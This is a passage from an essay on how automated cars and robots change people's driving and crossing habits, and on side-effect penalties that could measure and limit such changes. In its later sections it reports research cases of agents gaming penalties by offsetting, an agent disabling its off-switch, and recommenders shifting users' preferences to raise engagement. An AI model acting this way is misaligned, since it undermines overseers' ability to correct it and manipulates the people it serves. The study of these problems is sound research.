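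Until someone makes that comparison, the case for the entropy reward is weak, even setting aside whether keeping people unsure wrongs them. Its benefits have been shown mainly for robots whose aims conflict with people's, and drivers distrusted the cars that used a similar method. Giving way is the better default when it delays the car by only a few seconds. If the car has the right of way and would otherwise be stuck, it could insist openly, using a signal that other drivers can learn to read. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow automated cars limited variability to discourage exploitation. If regulators do, the variation could apply to when a car insists on its turn, but never to how hard it brakes when someone is in its way.

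## Habits that carry over to other people and situations

A driver who has learned to push past automated cars might do the same to human drivers, who may not brake as reliably. Carry-over is a change that a person learned around a robot and still shows when the robot is absent. It can happen in three ways.

Habits formed with robots can change how a person treats other people, as when a commuter used to automated cars closes the gap on a human driver at an on-ramp. They can also change her skills. Someone whose car steers and brakes for her every day may get worse at both, while someone who practises with a good robot may get better. When many people meet many robots, shared norms can change too. If most drivers in a city stop yielding at on-ramps, a newcomer learns from them not to yield, even if she has never met an automated car.

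Researchers can detect a change in manners or skill by testing the same person before and after she meets the robot, but a change in a norm would appear only in records of a whole town's traffic over several years.

### Following distance after automated driving

The clearest measurements concern time headway, the number of seconds between a car and the one in front. Automated vehicles can travel in platoons, convoys that can keep much smaller gaps than a human driver safely could because all their vehicles brake together. If drivers nearby copy those gaps, they risk a crash because they can't brake as quickly.

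In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (2014), Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues asked 30 people to follow a car along a simulated motorway. The surrounding traffic included platoons with headways of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, or no platoons. The researchers found an effect they call contagion, in which people followed their own lead car more closely next to the tightly spaced platoons than next to the widely spaced ones, and spent more time less than a second behind it.

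Gouy and colleagues found no carry-over from one platoon condition to the other and concluded that the effect on drivers is short-lived. However, this is a weak test of what people do when the robots are gone, because platoons were still present in the second condition. If tight spacing in a platoon leads drivers to follow more closely, wide spacing may lead them to leave larger gaps again, hiding whatever remained of the habit.

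More recent evidence suggests that traffic can change even when drivers' habits do not. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive in a simulator with four levels of automated trucks, from 20% to 80%. As the share of trucks rose, the proportion of following time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% (p = 0.006). This drop appears to come from people following trucks more often, rather than from learning to keep their distance. Drivers left longer gaps behind trucks, and the proportion of following time they spent behind one rose from 8% at the lowest level to 48% at the highest, but their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change.

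Drivers could produce these figures by keeping one fixed following habit behind trucks and another behind other vehicles. Suppose they follow at less than 1.5 seconds for 30.6% of the time behind other vehicles and 4.6% of the time behind trucks. The overall share is then 0.92 × 30.6 + 0.08 × 4.6 = 28.5% when trucks are rare and 0.52 × 30.6 + 0.48 × 4.6 = 18.1% when they are common. The average for a whole road can therefore change a lot without any carry-over. The experiment doesn't contradict the one by Gouy and colleagues, who studied platoons beside the driver, not the vehicle in front.

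Neither experiment tested people after the automated vehicles had left. Researchers in Aachen and Würzburg tested this in a simulator experiment published in 2014. Nineteen people drove by hand for 12 km behind a car travelling at 100 km/h. They then spent 33 km in an automated convoy, which kept them 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres) behind the car in front, before driving by hand for another 12 km.

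Excluding the first 2 km of each manual stretch, drivers' average headway was 2.7 seconds before the convoy and 2.1 seconds after it. At 100 km/h, that is a drop from 75 metres to 58 metres. Their average minimum headway fell from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds, and a few people followed at 0.5 seconds. In a comparison group of 22 people who drove manually the whole way, headways grew longer, so time at the wheel can't explain the drop.

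The effect faded quickly. People's gaps widened as they drove on, and about 10 km, or six minutes, after leaving the convoy, they were back to the headway they had kept just before joining it.

The researchers suggest that people's eyes may have adjusted to the short gap, so that an ordinary one looked larger than it was, or that people may have learned that driving so close did them no harm. The quick recovery fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a belief that short gaps are safe should last until something contradicts it. The short gap affected people even though more than 80% judged it "very close" and more than half rated the convoy "highly uncomfortable".

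In the same experiment, a researcher could easily mistake tiredness for a lost skill. After the convoy, people wandered more within their lane (the standard deviation of their position rose from 0.18 to 0.22 metres). But the comparison group, who had been steering all along, also got worse, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The long, monotonous drive is the more likely cause.

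The comparison group was added later, at a different university, and was five years younger on average, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The published test of the difference in headway has 21 degrees of freedom, but 41 people in two groups should give 39. The drop within the convoy group doesn't depend on that comparison, but its size is uncertain.

There is even less evidence that robots leave people with better skills, since Tian and colleagues measured people's steering only while their robot arm was teaching. Most of the people who refused to adapt in the table task also refused in the hallway task, but the robot was the same both times.

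The longest carry-over that any of these experiments measured lasted about six minutes, after 20 minutes in a convoy. The people in that experiment were being driven by the automation, not meeting an automated car as other road users. The commuter's encounters last a few seconds each, a day apart, for months. Her habit might fade as fast as the convoy drivers' did or become harder to change with each repetition, and no experiment described here was long enough to show which.

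### Drivers around robotaxis

Robotaxis give far more people far more exposure to automated driving than any simulator could, but most of the evidence from them concerns how people behave when a robotaxi is present.

The most detailed example is the analysis of cut-ins by Alhuraish and colleagues. The median gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers, and 68% of cut-ins in front of Waymo cars left less than 10 metres, against 52% for human drivers. The gap was still shorter for Waymo cars when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25).

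Alhuraish and colleagues also found that drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for drivers who cut in front of human-driven vehicles. They take this as support for the idea that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But a car that moves in ahead at a higher speed is pulling away, which makes a short gap less risky. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the merging car was going at least as fast as the Waymo. Drivers overtaking a slower car, with no intention of exploiting it, would produce the same pattern.

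None of this is carry-over, and the comparison could hide some. The human drivers were all within 75 metres of a Waymo, in cities where Waymo operates. If people there had already begun to cut in more closely on everybody, the 9.57 metres in front of human drivers would include that change, and the difference between the two figures would understate the robotaxis' effect. To rule this out, the recordings would need to begin before the robotaxis arrived.

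Several field studies reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* found that people also follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In one of them, drivers said they felt more comfortable following an automated Chevrolet Bolt than a human-driven car. Following this closely could cause harm if drivers kept doing it behind a human who brakes late or hard, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

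Crash reports don't show whether drivers follow Waymos too closely. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 while it was stopped at a sign or light and six while it was yielding. The count includes no figures for following distance, and a car that seldom runs into others will appear mostly in crashes where others run into it.

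Some drivers say openly that they take advantage of automated cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because she knows it will stop. The article suggests that this has reinforced poor driving habits. But her explanation applies only to automated cars, and gives her no reason to cut off a human driver who might not brake.

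This suggests that carry-over is most likely when a driver's habit has become so automatic that she no longer checks which kind of car she is facing, or when she can't tell the cars apart. A driver who does check can treat the two kinds differently, just as Chen and colleagues' drivers kept different gaps behind trucks. The commuter's habit might also carry over because she has changed her mind about something more general, such as whether a merging driver has any claim on her lane. Robotaxis are now easy to recognise by their sensors, which probably limits carry-over, but that would change if ordinary-looking cars used the same software.

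### When the company changes the car

A company can change its whole fleet's behaviour with a software update, so a habit can outlast the robot behaviour that produced it. In a December *Wall Street Journal* article, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported that Waymo had deliberately changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

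Bindley compares the cars to a rule-following man who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but Ludwick did not say that drivers had been exploiting the cars. His account is compatible with exploitation, since a car that everyone pushes past would hold up traffic. But a car that hesitates on a street full of double-parked vans would also hold up traffic, without anybody exploiting it.

In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a transcript of a radio interview, Bindley said that if a driver and a Waymo reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the driver go. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn, so a driver who learned from the earlier cars to go first every time has a habit that no longer fits. Pedestrians' habits can also become outdated. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as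 soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk.

According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that assertive drivers are "more predictable" because they do what people expect of other humans. This approach differs from the entropy reward, which keeps influence by leaving people unsure. If it works, it should also reduce carry-over, because people would have no separate habit to learn for a car that insists on its turn as a human driver would. A drawback may be that robotaxis pick up local drivers' faults. Bindley reports a police stop for an illegal U-turn and lane changes without a signal, although Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

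### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) predicts that automated cars will change the norm at crosswalks. It models a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Today pedestrians usually wait, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. An automated car won't be drunk or distracted, and its passengers can't make it bluff, so the pedestrian can safely step out and the car has to stop.

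A pedestrian's decision to step out in front of a car can depend heavily on how likely the car is to fail to stop. As an invented example, suppose that crossing now saves her 10 seconds and that she would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit, which is in line with what Soni and Fox expect people to feel about real traffic. If one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so she waits. If one automated car in ten million fails to stop, the expected loss is a tenth of a second, so she crosses.

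Going by the same numbers, a sensible pedestrian probably won't carry the habit over. Stepping out in front of a human driver still carries an expected loss of 1,000 seconds. If she can't tell which kind of car is coming, she should step out only when the average chance of a failure is below one in 100,000, which means about 99% of the cars must be automated. Until then, the danger is to pedestrians who have stopped making this calculation, and it would be greatest in the years when both kinds of car are common.

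Millard-Ball did not test the prediction with pedestrians. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, he says that automated cars "could change norms because of how safe people feel", and that he had not yet managed to step in front of one himself. Since then, evidence has come mostly from what people say they would do, which is weaker than evidence of what they actually do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists earlier surveys, including one from 2022 in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. They also saw less risk in crossing in front of automated cars and trusted them more.

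How people act around a real vehicle depends on why they think it is safe. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the three people who forced emergency stops said they would have been less aggressive without the human operator who could cut the power. By their own account, their boldness would not have fully carried over to a vehicle without that safeguard.

Robotaxis don't always give way to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a *Washington Post* article whose author recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk. This was a year before Bindley's report. A pedestrian who assumed, as the crosswalk game does, that the cars would stop could have been hurt, while one who had met these cars before would have learned to wait.

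If the norm did change, it could affect people who never stepped in front of a car. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary for town planners, describes two ways that cities might respond. They could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and enforcing jaywalking rules more strictly, or they could give more streets over to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of busy districts. In the first case, people who had always waited their turn would have to walk further to cross because others had learned that the cars would stop.

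## Measuring how much the robot changed a person's habits

If a council fences off its crossings because pedestrians have stopped waiting for cars, it may want to know how much of that change the automated cars caused. The same question applies to the commuter at the on-ramp. She yields less than she used to, but so might everyone else on her motorway. To work out the car's share, someone has to decide what to record about her, how to measure the difference between two habits, and what to compare her with.

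Penalties for side effects compare the state of the world with some other state. If the state contains only the positions and speeds of the cars, a merge after which everybody drives on normally counts as having no side effects, regardless of what the driver behind learned from it. For a changed habit to count as a change in the world, just as a broken vase does, the state must also include her policy, the way the planner of Sagheb and colleagues includes the response rule φ.

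### The distance between two habits

A policy gives the probability that she yields in each situation. One simple distance between two policies, π and π′, is a weighted average of the differences:

$$D(\pi, \pi') = \sum_s w(s)\,\big|\,\pi(\text{yield}\mid s) - \pi'(\text{yield}\mid s)\,\big|$$

Here $s$ runs through a fixed list of situations, such as a car nosing over ten metres ahead of her, and the weights $w(s)$ add up to 1. The list has to stay the same because her overall rate of yielding also depends on how the car merges. If the car begins to try tighter merges, she may refuse more of them without having changed her rule. The formula takes the size of each difference before averaging so that opposite changes don't cancel. A driver who now yields 20 percentage points more often to lorries and 20 points less often to small cars may have the same average as before, but the distance from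 her old policy is 20 points.

The weights determine how much each change counts. Suppose she yields 25 points less often to automated cars and 5 points less often to human drivers. With half the weight on each, the distance is 15 points. A company that put all the weight on its own cars would get 25 points, but it would leave out the carry-over to human drivers, which may do more harm.

### What to compare her with

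Suppose a driver yields to an automated car 70% of the time at first and 40% of the time after 60 encounters. Similar drivers who have never met the car yield 65% of the time by then. For simple arithmetic, assume all the merges are alike. Let $\pi_n$ be her policy after $n$ encounters, $\pi_n^{\varnothing}$ the policy she would have if the robot had stayed passive throughout, and $\pi_n^{(n-1)}$ the policy she would have if it had become passive only at encounter $n$.

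| Baseline | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How she acted before | $D(\pi_{60}, \pi_0)$ | 30 points |
| The robot passive throughout | $D(\pi_{60}, \pi_{60}^{\varnothing})$ | 25 points |
| The robot passive from now on | $D(\pi_{60}, \pi_{60}^{(59)})$ | About 0.4 points |

The before-and-after change of 30 points includes 5 that have nothing to do with the car. A penalty based on before-and-after change gives a robot a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, researchers at DeepMind tested this in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, agents with two of the three penalties took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have counted as a change. A robot car with such a penalty could likewise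 get more reward by keeping an impatient driver impatient.

The second comparison gives the induced shift, 25 points, and is the best measurement of the three, but it depends on finding similar drivers. If the others had started at 68% and fallen to 65%, the shift due to the car would be 30 − 3 = 27 points. A small sample also makes the estimate uncertain. If the 40% comes from only 20 merges, its standard error is about 11 points, and the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 46 points.

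The same baseline can backfire when it is used as a penalty. In another of the DeepMind tests, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without them. The researchers call this offsetting. A rehabilitation robot with this penalty might teach a patient to walk without a stick, collect its reward and then let her relapse.

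A robot that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment has no reason to offset earlier changes, since it is penalized for each change only once. However, this comparison divides the change in a driver's habit into very small pieces. The induced shift of 25 points over 60 encounters is about 0.42 points per encounter. If a designer tells the robot to ignore changes under 1 point, perhaps because small estimates are mostly noise, the penalty never applies, even though the habit moves by 25 points. The noise is a real problem, because a company would need roughly 100,000 merges in each of two groups of drivers for a 0.42-point difference to be twice its standard error. Applying the threshold to a running total of the changes would avoid the worst of this.

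The baseline also shifts as the driver's habit worsens. Once she yields only 40% of the time, doing nothing leaves her at 40%, so the penalty gives the car no reason to restore her old habit. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, restoring the habit would even raise it. If the baseline instead assumes the robot was passive throughout, restoring the habit lowers the penalty. The drawback is that this baseline also rewards the robot for undoing good changes it has caused, because the penalty treats good and bad changes the same way.

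### What a passive robot does

These measures give a definite number only after someone specifies what a passive robot does. The DeepMind researchers note that a car that takes no action on a winding road will crash, so a car compared with that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling its passenger's coffee. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

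A car that always gives way isn't a neutral baseline either. Cooper and colleagues' cautious car was about as passive as a car can be, and it taught people to push in. Suppose drivers who had met only that kind of car yielded 30% of the time after 60 encounters. The driver in the example yields 40% of the time, 10 points more than they do, so the car she met appears to have improved her manners. Compared with drivers who had met no automated car, it has made her yield 25 points less often. Both figures are correct. The first compares two designs for a car, and the second compares having the car with not having it.

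Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, showed in simulation that the choice can decide who goes first. Their car pays a penalty when its plan raises the other driver's costs, such as lost speed, above what they would have been in an alternative world:

$$\max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

Sun and colleagues measured how much a robot car inconveniences a person in a single encounter, compared with some alternative. In one scenario, the person wants to turn right into the car's path. If the alternative is a road without the robot, or a robot that does everything it can to help her, she would have turned immediately, so the car slows down and lets her in. If the alternative is a robot that keeps its speed, she would have had to wait anyway. The car then goes first, because doing so adds no inconvenience. A company that measured changes in habits would also have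 to choose what to compare against.

Nobody can directly observe how a person would have behaved if the robot had acted differently. Researchers can sometimes simulate the robot's alternative behavior, but the person's response is harder to simulate. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026), researchers edited recordings of a simulated robot to show it moving differently, but left the movements of the people around it unchanged because they could not predict how those people would have responded. That was reasonable for a study of how viewers judged the robot, but measuring how much a robot changed a person's habits requires an estimate of those responses.

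The definition of influence used by Sagheb and colleagues doesn't measure how much a robot changed a person's habits. It compares the person with a fixed baseline policy, so a driver who would have changed anyway can count as influenced. It also requires the robot to benefit, so it excludes any habit that a robot causes by accident and to its own disadvantage, such as a 25-point drop in yielding that makes it harder for the robot car to merge.

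### Adapting penalties designed for vases

Most side-effect penalties have the form $r - \beta d$, where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ is the deviation from the baseline and $\beta$ sets how much the deviation matters. The DeepMind researchers measure $d$ by relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent could reach every possible state:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

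Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $R(x;y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$, which is $\gamma^N$ if getting there takes $N$ steps. Suppose a car needs 50 encounters to restore a driver's old habit of yielding after two months of forced merges, but would have needed only five if it had stayed passive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reachability of the old habit falls from 0.951 to 0.605, which adds 0.346 to the sum. With $\gamma = 1$, both values are 1 and the penalty is zero, so a change in habit that the car could eventually undo counts as no change.

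The averaging makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can still reach the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible change. Under that measure, a robot that had permanently changed one driver's habits would get no larger penalty for changing a hundred drivers' habits.

But reachability describes what the robot can bring about. If the robot made a driver easier to influence, it could reach more states than before, and the formula does not count such gains. So the robot would receive no penalty for making a person more pliable, one of the changes people would most want to discourage.

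Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count gains as well as losses. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and makes it pay whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn in future from extra reward function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose a car has two extra goals, merging at this ramp in heavy traffic and overtaking the commuter. If it holds back today ($\varnothing$), it could earn 20 points from the first and 10 from the second. If it forces a merge, she becomes warier, and it could earn 18 and 11. The penalty is λ × (2 + 1) / 30 = 0.1λ.

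Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid actions such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a pacing human. With 30 extra reward functions generated at random, their full version passed all five tests, while an ordinary learning agent failed three. In a separate set of runs, five random functions were enough. They penalised gains as well as losses in what the agent could do because an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, since staying on took away none of its abilities. Applied to habits, a penalty on gains would catch a robot that makes a driver pliable, but it would also penalise one that makes her more patient. The DeepMind researchers point out more generally that such a penalty can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

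Turner and colleagues' penalty also depends on the agent's own ability to achieve a set of extra goals. When the commuter closes the gap on a human driver, the automated car's options don't change, so the penalty is zero unless a designer has included a goal that depends on how she treats other people. Random goals about the positions of cars would not capture this change in her driving.

*Be Considerate* comes closer, because its agents take account of their effects on others. At the end of its task, an agent receives a bonus equal to the reward that others can expect to earn from the state it has left, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", $\alpha_2$. In one version, the agent is penalized for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gets no credit for leaving them better off. In one test, two agents needed the same key to build a box. With a coefficient below 1/90, the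 first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. With a coefficient between 1/90 and 1, the first agent gave up one point to return the key, and the other scored −33. A very small coefficient was enough because returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90.

The method is hard to apply to habits because the other agents in these experiments follow fixed policies, so they can lose a key but can't learn. To adapt it, a designer would have to give the car a model of how the commuter changes, and count the effects of her new policy on the drivers who merge in front of her next. The result would measure harm, not the size of the shift. If she yielded less often but nobody lost any time or safety, the penalty would be zero, even though the induced shift would still be 25 points.

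### A test with simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, predicted shifts in people's preferences, compared them with a baseline and penalised them. They studied software that picks articles or videos, which can raise engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

In their simulation, a user's preferences are a vector $u$, an item is a vector $x$, and her engagement with it is $x^T u$, which is high when the two point the same way. At each step the recommender shows a selection, the user picks an item, and her preferences may shift. The researchers took the rule for these shifts from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be convenient. They also made users more predictable in two regions of preference space, so that a recommender could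 benefit from moving people there.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. It estimates a user's next preferences, and the researchers adjust it until those preferences predict her actual choices. They have to assume how choices follow from preferences, since nobody can observe preferences directly.
2. Run the network forward with a new recommender. It predicts a choice, adds that choice to the record, and repeats, which gives an expected path of preferences before anybody has met the new system.
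3. Choose some "safe" paths to compare this with. The researchers used the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if the selections were random, which they call natural shifts.
4. Score the items she picks by her current preferences and also by the two safe ones, and train the recommender on all three scores.

The distance in step 4 is the engagement her picks get under her current preferences minus the engagement the same picks would get under the safe preferences. The distance is large if she now enjoys things she would have disliked had she been left alone.

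The researchers trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The next table shows the average total scores when the recommender learned from the simulated users themselves. A short-sighted recommender maximises engagement at the current step, and a long-term one maximises total engagement.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
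| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, from users who ended up choosing things they would have slightly disliked at the start. With the penalty, it did much better by the two safe standards. The sum improved partly because the researchers trained the penalised versions to maximise it. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

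The "distance" can also be negative, unlike a distance in the usual sense. For the penalised long-term recommender, the gap from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because users' picks suited their old tastes better than their new ones. One user's positive shift can therefore cancel another's negative one. The distance defined earlier for drivers avoids this by using absolute values, but it doesn't show whether a change suits the person.

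A real company would have only the learned model, not the users' true preferences. The model scored the unpenalised long-term recommender at 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true figure was −1.09, so it failed to detect the harm from the most harmful recommender. It still ranked the penalised version higher (14.87 against 8.91), and a penalised recommender trained entirely inside the model scored 15.52 when tested on the simulated users. The ranking was reliable here, but a company that relied on the absolute figure would have approved a harmful system.

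### What a car company could copy

The sequence would work for a fleet of cars. A company could fit a model of how drivers' yielding changes with experience, simulate a planned merging policy before release, and compare the predicted habits with a baseline. It could also check the model from observable behavior alone. When Carroll and colleagues gave their network a wrong assumption about how users choose, it predicted users' choices less accurately. The company could similarly test whether its model predicts which drivers brake.

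The baseline is harder to copy for cars, because showing people random videos is easy and harmless, but no company can run a car that acts at random. It would have to compare places instead, for example by launching in some towns months before others and recording how drivers merge in both groups. Records that began after the launch would describe drivers whom the cars had already changed. Carroll and colleagues propose a way round this problem for recommender systems. One network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and a second predicts how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. The paper doesn't report a test of this procedure, which would be a poor substitute for measuring drivers before the launch.

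The method also needs varied data, because the network can predict the effect of a new policy only if the records cover a range of old ones. The cars in a fleet tend to run the same software. Updates provide some variety, but every car gets them at once, so a later change in drivers' behaviour could be due to the update, the season or a news story. A company would learn much more by giving different versions to different cities.

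Recommender users and drivers differ in who is harmed when their habits change. A recommender's user suffers from her own changed tastes, so scoring items by her earlier preferences is at least a rough measure of harm to her. But a commuter may be perfectly happy never to yield. Her initial preferences would count only her earlier arrival and miss the harm to people trying to merge.

### Effects that arrive late

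A habit may take weeks to appear, so comparing an action with doing nothing at that moment is an especially weak measure. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can disable its off-switch, with an extra reward function that gives 1 point for every step in which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch now is worth only 1 point more than waiting one step, since the agent could still disable it then. But it is worth up to 1/(1 − γ) points more than never disabling it, which is 250 points with their γ of 0.996. A car that compares merging today with waiting until tomorrow makes the same mistake, because it will be able to merge again tomorrow.

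The remedy is to compare two imagined futures, one with today's merge and one without, in which the robot is passive from then on. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later point. The DeepMind researchers add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. This weighting matters a great deal for habits. If each step is one encounter, a change that appears 60 encounters later has a weight of 0.55 relative to an immediate one when γ is 0.99, and 0.002 when γ is 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the car in effect plans as if habits did not exist. The comparison also relies on the model of the driver, which has to predict her behaviour 60 encounters ahead.

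### Leaving the car able to merge

The car can't merge unless somebody makes room, so a penalty on every effect it has on people would keep it on the ramp. Measuring changes in people's policies instead of their actions removes much of this problem. If the commuter's policy is to yield when a car starts to merge, and she yields, her policy hasn't changed and the car gets no penalty. The car is penalized only if the merge changes her policy.

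Every merge teaches her something, though, so the size of the penalty still matters. In the earlier example, the car lost 4 points if it merged and the driver yielded, 13 if it merged and she refused, and 12 if it stayed out. If she yields with probability $p$, merging is therefore better than staying out by $9p - 1$ points, or 5.3 points at 70%. Suppose that each merge shifts her by 0.42 points and that the car pays β for each point. A car that looks only at the current encounter then merges as long as

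$$9p - 1 > 0.42\beta.$$

With β = 5, the car keeps merging until the driver yields only about 34% of the time. With β = 10, it stops at about 58%, and with β = 13 it never merges. A designer who misjudged β by a third could get a car that never merges or one that wears out the driver's patience. Turner and colleagues found a similar sharp threshold in their grid worlds, where an agent with λ above 1 never went to its goal.

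Someone could try to tune the weight, λ, as the system runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ online to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For habits, someone would have to decide which outcomes are undesirable and then detect them. By the time a shift of 25 points is visible in the records, the car has already caused it.

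*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI system whose actions can change what a person wants. Each objective either led to influence that people would object to or was too cautious, and some were so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many settings. Judging everything by the person's initial wishes can lock her into them. If she starts with a bad habit, a system with that objective will act to preserve that habit.

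For a car, a limit on the total shift might work better than a penalty for each merge. A company could let its cars shift each driver by, say, 10 points. At 0.42 points per merge, that would permit about 24 merges in front of the same person before the cars held back until the shift faded. The limit would have to apply to the whole fleet, because ten cars with separate limits could together shift one driver by far more than 10 points.

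## When a changed habit is the robot's side effect, and who is responsible

Before a company can limit how far its cars shift a driver's habits, it has to decide which shifts count. Few people would object to a robot that leads its partner to a better way of carrying a table, but many would object to a drone that keeps people unsure of its aims so that they step aside. It is harder to judge a car that trains drivers to yield because its reward rises when they yield, or a car so cautious that drivers learn to push ahead of it, though nobody wanted that.

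There are at least four ways to decide who is responsible when a robot changes a person's habits. One is to treat people as adapting to every machine by their own choice, so that nobody owes them anything. Another is to hold the makers responsible for every change that the robot caused and that they could have foreseen. Narrower views hold them responsible only for changes that the robot planned to increase its own reward, or only for changes that the person would not endorse.

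### The driver's own choice

Regular passengers learn where to stand on a platform so that the train doors open in front of them, and nobody holds the railway responsible for the habit. The commuter's habit looks much the same. She chose to stop yielding, and she is the one who endangers a human driver when she closes the gap on him. Blaming the car's maker treats an adult as if she had no judgement of her own.

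The argument is strongest for the cautious car. In Cooper and colleagues' one-lane bridge study, far more people called that car's driving fair than called their own fair, so most seem to have accepted that any fault was theirs.

But one person's responsibility does not rule out anyone else's. A barman who keeps serving a drunk customer shares the blame if the customer drives home. The human driver at the on-ramp also chose nothing, and he bears much of the risk.

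The argument also depends on people knowing what they are responding to. The planner of Sagheb and colleagues chooses its merges partly for their effect on the driver's response rule, whereas a railway does not predict where each passenger will stand and move the doors to change her habits. The drone's reward goes further, increasing when the drone leaves people unsure of its goal. Someone who steps back from that drone has made a choice, but without information she needed to choose well.

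### Changes the company could foresee

A company sees how thousands of drivers respond to its cars, while each driver sees only her own encounters, so the company is better placed to notice a habit forming and act on it. A rule based on foresight also means that nobody has to find out what the robot's planner was doing or what the driver was thinking, and it covers cautious cars. Cooper and colleagues showed in 2019 that people exploit such cars. In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues warned that drivers may become aggressive around cars that always yield, and also around cars that repeatedly merge in front of them. A company that launches either kind of car now can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen these effects.

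The rule has to depend on what a competent company would have foreseen, rather than what the company in question actually foresaw. Otherwise, a company whose planner predicts drivers' response rules would be responsible for a shift in those rules, while a competitor with a cruder planner could teach drivers the same habit and avoid responsibility by claiming that it did not foresee the change.

The more serious objection is that the rule covers too many changes. Drivers learn something from every merge, and the table-carrying robot foreseeably changed how people carried the table. Every design changes habits, since a cautious car makes drivers pushier and an unpredictable one makes them tense. If a company had to prevent every foreseeable change, it could not run any cars.

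A company can answer for a change without preventing it, a distinction that objection misses. It can measure the effect, explain why it accepts the change, and correct it if it turns out to be harmful. The cautious car's maker may have a good explanation, because fewer collisions are worth some bad manners. A company that could have foreseen a change has to explain it, but has not necessarily done anything wrong.

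### Changes the robot planned

If a planner passes up half its merges so that a driver stays willing to yield in the other half, her willingness is part of the plan and hard to describe as a side effect. On this view, the complaint is that the planner used her, which is manipulation rather than carelessness.

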